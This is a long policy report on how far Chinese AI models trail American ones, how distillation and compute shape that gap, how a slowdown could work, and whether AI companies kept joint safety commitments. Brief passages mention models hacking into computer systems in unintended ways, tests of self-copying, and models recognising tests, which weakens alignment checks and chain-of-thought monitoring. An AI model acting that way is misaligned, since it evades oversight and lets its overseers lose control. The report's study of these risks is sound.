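Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch dates models by public release. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the gap, because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

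Some measures show a much smaller gap. A Stanford study found that China had almost caught up in model performance, according to Rogelberg (2026), *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, traces that finding to Arena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer. The best American model led there by 2.7% in March. Such votes are a poor guide to how well models handle long coding tasks or hacking. On the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.2 recently scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

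ChinaTalk uses an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, to work out how much of their position Chinese companies owe to drafting. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, this should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the gap Epoch observes.

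An August 2026 IFP report instead puts the compute advantage at about 10 times and the lead at about eight months. It says that countering distillation could add roughly seven months, citing an unnamed "US industry estimate". Both accounts imply a lead of 13 to 15 months without distillation. ChinaTalk's author suspects that drafting is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, since distillation is only one part of it.

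### How long overtaking would take

These estimates allow a rough test of the objection. Suppose Chinese companies can match a public American model after seven months by copying, or after 13 months by their own work. Suppose also that copying lets them catch up with the leaders but not overtake them, because they would then have no better model to copy.

If the American companies stopped completely, Chinese companies would catch up after seven months by learning from models that are already public. They would then have to rely on their own work and move ahead only after 13 months.

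Pacing would give the leaders more time. If the leaders halved their speed and the followers kept theirs, a seven-month lead would disappear after 14 months. But if the followers depended on drafting as described above, they would overtake after 26 months. These figures rest on uncertain estimates and assume that Chinese compute keeps growing at its usual rate, but they still show why the observed gap is a poor measure of how long the leaders could slow down without being overtaken. On these figures, Amodei's limit would be closer to 13 months than to seven.

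The usual way of measuring the gap could also mislead governments during a slowdown. "Months behind" normally means how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. If American companies stopped today, Chinese companies would remain seven months behind by the usual measure until they caught up, while the time they needed to catch up would fall from seven months to zero.

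In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be if the United States slowed down. They separate what China can do with its own compute, talent and data from what it gets from America, including smuggled chips and the use of American models in research.

Qian doubts that a better estimate would settle the matter. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with pacing, nobody had a clear answer. Their policies implied that a larger lead is always better, which would mean there is never a right time to slow down.

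### If the leaders used less compute

In one of the two kinds of slowdown ChinaTalk considers, a rule limits how much compute companies may use or how much of their research AI may automate. American companies would then lose part of their lead, but ChinaTalk does not expect them to lose all of it.

Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the one before, so a lead can be measured in doublings of compute. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, and if those give a lead of 13 months, each gives about 3.25. Halving the leaders' compute would therefore set them back about three months. This assumes a steady relation between compute and progress, which might not hold after a sudden cut.

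The effect on the actual gap depends on how drafting changes. If drafting always recovers 6.5 months, Chinese companies gain the full three months from each halving. If it always recovers half of the lead, they gain only half as much, because there is less to copy.

| American compute advantage | Lead from compute alone | Lead if drafting recovers 6.5 months | Lead if drafting recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
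| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times | 9.8 months | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months | None | 3.3 months |

American companies could therefore halve their compute and stay ahead, but if they cut it to a quarter, they might lose the whole lead.

Other estimates imply that cutting compute would set a company back further. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025) equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. That is 3.6 to 7.2 months for each doubling, so at the upper end, halving compute once would set a company back by about the whole observed gap.

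Unlike a one-time cut, a lasting cap on American compute would keep shrinking the lead as Chinese compute grew. If American compute stayed fixed while Chinese compute doubled every nine months, the rate Epoch gives for AI computing capacity worldwide, the lead from compute alone would shrink by about three months every nine months. To prevent this, a cap would need to rise over time or apply in China too.

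The effect of a limit on automated research is harder to calculate. In August, IFP found only limited evidence that automation was speeding up AI progress in general, although METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. If automation is speeding up American companies, a rule that removed only that extra speed would stop their lead from growing but would not shrink it. Chinese companies could still automate their own research, but with weaker models and less compute.

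### If the leaders released models later

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, companies keep building at full speed but hold finished models back for longer safety tests. ChinaTalk does not count this as pacing, because capabilities grow as fast as before.

A delay keeps the newest models from Chinese companies as well as from customers. If drafting is worth about six months and American companies hold their models for six months longer, their rivals lose about six months of new material. The table uses the same assumptions as before for a model that an American company finishes in month 0.

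| Delay before release | Chinese match by drafting | Chinese match by own work | Lead in finished models | Lead in public models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 7 | Month 13 | 7 months | 7 months |
| 3 months | Month 10 | Month 13 | 10 months | 7 months |
| 6 months | Month 13 | Month 13 | 13 months | 7 months |
| 9 months | Month 16 | Month 13 | 13 months | 4 months |

Delaying a model's release by up to about six months leaves the gap between American and Chinese companies' public models unchanged and widens the gap between the best models each side has finished. With a longer delay, Chinese companies would catch up through their own work before the release, and the American company would only lose customers by holding the model back. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose some revenue in any slowdown, but not all of it would go to Chinese companies.

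These results assume that nothing leaks during the delay. A thief who took the weights would have the model at once, and IFP expects foreign governments to try especially hard to steal a model that could automate AI research.

Delaying a model's release also does little to reduce the risk that the company loses control of it internally, unless the company uses the time to test the model before relying on it. IFP warns that a growing gap between the models a company uses and those available to the public could concentrate power in that company.

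### Can companies stop distillation?

In early 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all published information about distillation by Chinese companies, which all three considered a breach of their terms of service. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, called Anthropic's report the most detailed. It described more than 16 million exchanges through over 24,000 accounts, which Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

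MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges and concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software with little supervision. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba collected 151 million of them, according to ChinaTalk, and focused on software engineering and long tasks.

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use classifiers to detect extraction attempts. OpenAI says that in its own tests, attackers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. The Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic also charges for suspicious requests that its models refuse. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers collect 90 to 99% less data because of its measures, but it expects them to find ways around the safeguards.

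Even a large cut could leave a useful number of messages. Cutting 180 million messages by 90 to 99 percent would leave between 1.8 million and 18 million. The upper figure is more than Anthropic disclosed in February, and the lower one is more than twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment. Each message is less useful without the reasoning, but researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary.

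Coding ability is especially hard to protect from copying. The model's file edits and tests are often run on the customer's own computer, so the customer has to see which actions the model takes. A follower can copy those actions and run the resulting code to check it. Chinese resellers also offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data.

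The companies have a commercial interest in these disclosures because Chinese models compete with theirs, often at a much lower price. Outsiders also can't check most of the account records. Anthropic argues that action against distillation and gaps in chip controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. But the countermeasures may cost Anthropic 5 to 7% of its revenue, which suggests it considers the problem real.

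China denies extracting capabilities from American models, the Associated Press reported in *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted technique. American companies disagree about how to treat it. In a letter that OpenAI later signed, several of them urged policymakers not to confuse distillation with unlawful misappropriation, according to CEPA, a policy institute.

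Stopping distillation would widen the gap, but it would also make Chinese companies less dependent on American progress. In the example above, they would still overtake a frontier moving at half speed after 26 months, because the timing depends on their own work. If losing access to American models pushed them to do more original research, they might overtake it sooner.

### What could make followers faster

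Chinese companies already make important discoveries of their own. AI Under Heaven says they lead the world in research on making models more efficient, but mostly use the results to build products that imitate American ones. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. Chinese media paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could close the gap but would make it hard to go further. A company with that policy would lose less from an American slowdown than one that relies on distilling American models.

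ChinaTalk argues that companies with more compute can run more experiments, so there is little reason to expect those with less to innovate faster. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%. He was not asked what would happen if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down.

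More chips would help Chinese companies both innovate and distill. IFP estimates that the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China but have access to only about ten times as much, because Chinese companies also get it through approved sales, smuggling, foreign manufacturing and cloud rental. The White House has asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. By the arithmetic above, doubling Chinese compute would reduce the American lead as much as halving American compute. Chinese companies have recently found it harder to get computing power, and Tom's Hardware reported that Zhipu had allegedly delayed releases as a result.

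A follower could also make progress that outsiders do not see. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, told TIME that the best metrics are numbers "we don't have." Chinese companies have usually released models quickly, but one that expected to take the lead would have more reason to keep its best model private.

The largest uncertainty is how much Chinese companies depend on copying American models. IFP's estimate of 6.5 months rests partly on a few experiments, such as DeepSeek's, that may not show how much distillation contributes to a frontier model. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI developer Zyphra, argues that distilled data mainly prepares a model for reinforcement learning, which produces the large gains. The essay suggests that Chinese companies could hire experts at home to write comparable data, and that they distill because it is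 much cheaper. If so, losing the ability to copy American models would raise their costs but slow them by less than 6.5 months.

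## Have AI companies kept the safety promises they made together?

AI companies have made five joint safety commitments since 2023: two at the White House, one at a summit in Seoul, one through an industry alliance in China and one in Paris. They have mostly kept the parts that cost little. There is little public evidence about whether they have kept the more expensive parts, partly because they seldom promised to provide it. Joint commitments should be easier to keep than single-company pledges, because a company that tests its models and guards them against theft should not fall behind if every competitor has promised to do the same.

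### Who promised what

| Commitment | Companies that signed | Notable absentees | Main duties | Deadlines | Outside checks | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | xAI, Mistral AI, all Chinese developers | Test models, share information about risks, protect weights, publish reports | None | Outside testers examine models, but nobody checks compliance | None |
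| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first, later 20, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu | Alibaba, Apple, DeepSeek, Moonshot | Publish a safety framework, set risk thresholds, stop if a model cannot stay below them | February 2025 for the frameworks | Nobody checks compliance | None |
| China's AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | 17, plus 5 in July 2025, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek | All developers outside China | Assess models before release, keep testing them, repair flaws | None reported | None reported | None reported |
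| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceXAI | Amazon, Microsoft, all foreign developers | Set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside audit and a board committee | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | An auditor hired by each company | None |
| Paris call for AI safety and security, November 2026 | 10, including Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI | Google, Meta, SpaceXAI, all Chinese developers | Disclose risks, allow independent evaluation, report serious incidents, be able to shut models down | None | Independent experts evaluate models | None |

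Anthropic and OpenAI signed all four commitments made outside China. Only the Seoul commitments include both American and Chinese companies, so the other four do little to address the objection that foreign rivals will carry on. In Gan's model, a speed limit is what would change the incentive to race, and none of the five commitments sets one.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, the Biden administration secured voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Each promised to:

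1. test its models for dangerous abilities, with both internal and outside testers (a practice called red-teaming)
2. share information about risks with other companies and governments
3. protect unreleased model weights from theft
4. reward outsiders who find flaws
5. help people recognize AI-generated sound and images
6. report publicly on its models' capabilities, limits and risks
7. do research on risks to society
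8. use AI to address major problems such as climate change and cancer, and help people understand the technology

The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best model. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

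A year after the commitments, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* described compliance as patchy. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses the companies' safety work, said most of them technically met most commitments, but often weakly. The promise to reward people who find flaws was so vague that a company could keep it while refusing to pay for many flaws in its AI models. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta did not pay for jailbreaks, which are ways to make a model ignore its safeguards. Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the commitments mentioned this ability. Meta said it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be an earlier sign of the same danger.

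Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) published the first comprehensive assessment, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. A company earned a point if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

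The 16 companies averaged 52%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce scored between 50% and 53%, and Cohere scored 43%. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI scored 37%, and Apple came last with 13%.

The results for individual indicators show which promises the companies found easy:

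| What the company had to show | Companies that showed it |
|---|---|
| It reports what its models can do | 16 |
| It belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| It reports which uses of its models are inappropriate | 15 |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 |
| It belongs to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
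| Its tests cover every kind of danger named in the commitments | 2 |
| It gives its trust and safety team enough resources or authority | 2 |
| It has a program to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| It helps citizens understand the technology | 0 |

All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that this consortium shared information about risks.

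Companies averaged 92% on labeling AI-generated sound and images, the highest average for any commitment. But eight of the 16 companies received full marks because they did not make models that produce either. The other eight averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each earning two of the three available points. One passage of the paper gives the average as 22.9%, but the companies' individual scores average 17%.

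These scores measure what companies disclose, so they can miss good conduct that companies keep private. The companies promised public reports only in the sixth commitment, and describing their security in detail could help thieves. A score of zero for protecting weights therefore does not mean a company left them unprotected. Some of the 16 also developed few models of their own and had little to protect. But Wang and colleagues note that at least one company met each security indicator, so the others could probably have disclosed more without putting their weights at risk.

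Companies can also earn points for statements or gestures that achieve little. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI earned every point for red-teaming, but Transformer cites a Washington Post report that the company rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. The indicators cover whether a company tests its models and for which dangers, but not whether it allows enough time.

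### The Frontier Model Forum

The six companies with the highest scores were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. They averaged 74%, compared with about 40% for the other ten companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the nonprofit forum in July 2023, the same month as the first White House commitments, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum publishes technical reports, partly to help its members keep voluntary commitments.

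Membership alone could earn a company one of the 30 points, which was given for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. One point equals about 3 percentage points, so that point explains only a small part of the gap. The forum may also have improved its members' conduct, but they include the leading American developers, which probably had larger safety teams and more to report before they joined.

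The first seven companies to sign the commitments also scored higher, averaging 69%. Wang and colleagues suggest that their business practices were already closer to what the commitments required. Six of the seven belong to the forum, so the effect of signing early is hard to separate from the effect of membership. The seventh, Inflection, scored no better than many later signatories.

### The Seoul commitments

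At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models' risks below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds.

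This is the closest any joint commitment comes to a promise to stop. But each company chooses its own thresholds, decides whether a model has reached them, and may change them later.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks when the summit began. By one count in 2025, eight of the 20 signatories still had none, and the other nine had published their first framework after promising to do so. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline.

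Governments did little to follow up. Transformer's *Leaked* reported that a draft of the February 2025 summit statement did not build on any commitments from the earlier summits.

Companies could easily change what their frameworks said, as OpenAI did when it added a clause on careless rivals and Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. Both companies were preparing for conduct that their main rivals had promised in Seoul to avoid. Neither seems to have trusted that promise enough to rely on it, though Askell and colleagues list trust among the conditions for cooperation. It is unclear whether either change broke the Seoul commitments, because both companies still had frameworks after rewriting them.

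Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a test from political theory that helps explain this weakness. An organization is accountable if:

- outsiders can see what it does
- a competent body can require it to justify its conduct
- that body can impose consequences

Published frameworks partly meet the first condition, but nothing in the Seoul commitments meets the other two. By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices that use AI before they go on sale, publishes summaries of its decisions and can withdraw its authorization. Rost compares six ways of governing AI and considers voluntary commitments by AI companies the weakest in design. He includes them because, in practice, they govern the most capable models.

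### China's industry commitments

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a parallel set of promises, the AI Safety Commitments, which 17 companies signed in December 2024 through China's state-backed AI Industry Alliance. The companies promised to assess the safety of models before releasing them, continue testing them afterward and deal with security flaws promptly.

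An updated version followed in July 2025, with five new signatories. Its signatories also promise to strengthen their assessment of how people could misuse AI in "frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues think the phrase may refer to catastrophic misuse, but the wording lets companies decide what it covers.

Chinese law already required some of what the companies promised. Since August 2023, companies have had to register many public-facing AI models and pass a security assessment before release. These assessments mainly cover issues such as political content, discrimination and reliability. The commitments add tests throughout a model's life and checks of its alignment.

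There is little public evidence of what the companies have done as a result. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models' ability to hack and to copy themselves, but it did not publish the results. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators require companies to evaluate catastrophic risks and maintain safety frameworks, which suggests they consider the voluntary promises insufficient. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a model framework in July 2025. It has "yellow lines" that call for extra safeguards and "red lines" that can lead to limits on further development or release, but companies do not have to adopt it.

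The Chinese developer Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments under its old name, Zhipu, has since acted much as these promises would require. It delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 so the model could be tested for safety. But the model's unexpected hacking ability gave Z.ai good reason to delay even without the commitments.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its text, most of which appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, commits each company to four layers of oversight:

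1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They must also keep models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator carries out its own checks.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

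The requirement about hacking responds to the break-ins of the preceding months. But the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are good enough. A company could pass its audit with weak controls if it ran them as designed.

Common standards would help to prevent this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards. But these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

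The original text contained no dates. On 3 December, after a meeting with the companies, the White House announced several, which CNA reported:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for its controls.
- Also by 31 January, each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet and review its compliance.

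None of these dates has passed, so it is too early to say whether the companies have kept the Accord. It will be easy to check whether each company has hired an auditor, but harder to find out whether the auditor can examine unreleased models, whether all six companies use the same minimum standards, and what happens after a failed audit. The auditors may start work a month before those standards exist.

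The public may not learn the results, because the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board and none of the four layers requires the company to publish what they find. The 2023 commitments had a similar flaw. After studying them, Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish a report on what they had done to keep each promise, for example six months after signing.

For Anthropic and OpenAI, the outside audit adds little to what they had already promised. Both had agreed earlier in September to accept embedded evaluators, who should have more access than an ordinary auditor. The Accord probably matters more for the other four companies. Google, for example, disclosed its models' break-ins only after a newspaper asked about them. A working internal team and an outside auditor would make it harder for a company to overlook such incidents or keep them from its board.

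### The Paris call

The Paris call for AI safety and security followed on 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France. The governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it. According to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), a Turkish news report, the companies that signed were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society groups also signed, including SaferAI.

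ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) sets out the terms, based on a statement from the French presidency. Developers of advanced models promise to:

- tell the public about their models' capabilities, limits and known risks
- let qualified independent experts evaluate the models
- have ways to shut the models down
- strengthen their internal oversight

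Governments, developers and researchers also promise to create a common framework for evaluating models, especially for hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They promise to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository, and to improve early warnings and reports of serious incidents. Governments plan to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

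The public repository would correct an important weakness of the earlier commitments by letting outsiders compare companies using the same kinds of results, without searching hundreds of documents as Wang and colleagues did. But each company would still have a reason to call an embarrassing result sensitive, and it is not clear who would decide what counts as sensitive.

The French presidency described the Paris call as the first declaration to bring together company commitments for a coordinated international response to the risks of the most advanced models. The Seoul commitments had already done much of this, with more companies and a deadline. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the presidency's statement includes no timetable or sanctions for the call.

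Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, BetaKit reported. The US Treasury secretary and the leaders of Britain and Japan attended, but Britain and Japan are not on the list of signatories either. Japan's prime minister said countries could choose different ways to monitor models. Britain wants to raise AI safety during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies, which could bring in some of the governments that did not sign.

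The call set no deadlines, and the signatories had only a few weeks to act on it before early December. A fair first test will be whether the repository appears with results for Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest models. Both companies already publish many test results, so copying these into a new database would achieve little. Results from independent evaluators, including unfavorable ones, would add much more.

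### What would have happened anyway?

A company can keep a promise by doing what it would have done anyway. All 16 companies that signed the White House commitments reported what their models could do. Customers want this information, and Wang and colleagues attribute the reporting to market forces. Many of the companies that labeled AI-generated content followed an existing industry standard, which several of them had helped to develop. Companies scored lowest on promises that required them to spend money, give outsiders access or expose their own weaknesses.

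Some companies fulfilled the demanding promise to give government testers access much later than others. By the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* reports that the institute, now called CAISI, later announced expanded agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The announcement came a day after news that the White House was considering a plan to vet models. The timing suggests that the prospect of government action influenced the companies more than the promises of 2023, which xAI had never signed.

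The Seoul commitments provide the best evidence that a joint promise changed what companies did. Nine companies without a safety framework promised to write one and then did, some of them in the month of the deadline. They had other reasons too, since the European Union was preparing its own rules and the leading companies had already shown what a framework could look like. But the joint promise and its deadline probably made some of them act sooner, and without it a few might not have acted at all.

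It is harder to find evidence that any joint commitment stopped a company from doing something it wanted to do. The companies attributed their 2026 pauses to failures in their own systems or to their own policies. Signing may have made a pause easier to defend inside a company, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

The 2023 White House commitments also outlived President Biden's executive order on AI, which the next administration revoked. They could do so because they did not depend on who was in office. But they gave nobody the job of checking whether companies kept them.

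### Did the promises prepare the way for law?

Supporters of voluntary commitments defend them as a first step. Several people told the publication Transformer in 2024 that companies can adopt commitments faster than legislatures can pass laws, and that commitments let policymakers see how a rule might work before they impose it. Shannon Kellogg, a vice president at Amazon, said the White House commitments had become a foundation for the company's work with governments around the world.

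The history of safety frameworks supports this defense. A few companies adopted them first, and the Seoul commitments spread them to more. California, New York and the European Union later made rules on frameworks, and Zhang and colleagues describe these rules as a growing international consensus. Legislators could study existing frameworks when they wrote the rules, and companies that already had a framework had less reason to claim that writing one was impossible.

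But the laws also kept one of the voluntary system's weaknesses, because the company still writes much of the framework. The commitments helped legislators less where companies disclosed little. After the White House commitments, 11 of the 16 companies had published no examples of how they protected model weights, so legislators who wanted a rule on this had few to work from.

Illinois already required outside safety audits when the companies signed the Accord, and California passed laws on validating AI auditors soon after, according to Crowell & Moring. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, contains many of the Accord's principles. The Accord could still help such a bill by showing that six leading companies consider independent audits practical.

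Voluntary promises can also delay legislation. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment may give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. Trump presented the Accord as "self-policing", and its text suggests only that turning its steps into law "may make sense" as the technology develops. If the companies meet the deadlines in December and January, people could use their success to argue that no law is needed. Chris Painter of METR told Transformer in 2024 that voluntary testing could not be enough indefinitely, and that there would eventually have to be "external assessments with teeth."

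## Have rival AI companies agreed to slow down, and may they?

AI companies have made five joint commitments since 2023, all about safety practices. None requires them to slow down, so a company can keep all five while developing AI as fast as it can. A commitment to slow down would restrict development itself. It could halt training for a fixed time, require a wait between models, or set a limit on capability that companies may exceed only after meeting a safety condition.

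The Seoul commitments come closest to a shared limit, but each company sets its own, so its rivals cannot tell in advance where it would stop.

### Attempts to limit speed

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking for a six-month pause. Its signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. No leading company paused. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

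*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by AI company employees in July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It did not ask the government to slow anything down yet. The signatories argued that society may need "the option to buy time" and currently has no way to do so across the whole frontier. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved. The statement did not commit the signatories' employers to anything.

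In September, Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

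Amodei committed Anthropic only to the embedded evaluators, who could check whether a company keeps a promise to slow down but would not slow it down themselves. He gave no figure for the limits on progress and warned that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support.

Other leaders replied within hours, as Berkowitz (2026) recounted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Musk wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier." Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. Berkowitz describes this as the four biggest AI developers endorsing a slower pace. This matches what they said, but none of the three who replied named a pace or a starting date. Musk had signed the 2023 letter, although Berkowitz writes that he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg, who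 saw no need for a joint slowdown, did not join them.

OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, a post by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence, which usually means AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

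They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier company should be willing to say the same. But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen after a breach, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea". OpenAI has not yet agreed to stop at any particular point.

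| Attempt | Limit on speed | Did any company accept a binding limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | No training beyond GPT-4 for at least six months | No |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | None yet, only tools for a later slowdown | No |
| Amodei's three steps, September 2026 | Limits on the rate of progress, without figures | No |
| Altman and Brockman's post, November 2026 | A series of ceilings on capability, without figures | No |

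Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research does limit its speed. But the wait applies only to Anthropic, which can drop it at any time.

### Measuring capability for a shared limit

A common ceiling requires a measure that every company can apply in the same way. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested one eight days before Altman and Brockman's post. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. He works with its logarithm:

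L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(tᵢ)

T is the number of tokens in a test text, and p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the i-th token, based on the text before it. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, e^(−L) is the typical probability the model gave to the correct token.

*OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports the scores below, which OpenAI measured on parts of its internal code that it kept out of training.

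| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that none of them will cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. He expects today's methods of checking alignment to become less reliable as models improve and recognize tests more often.

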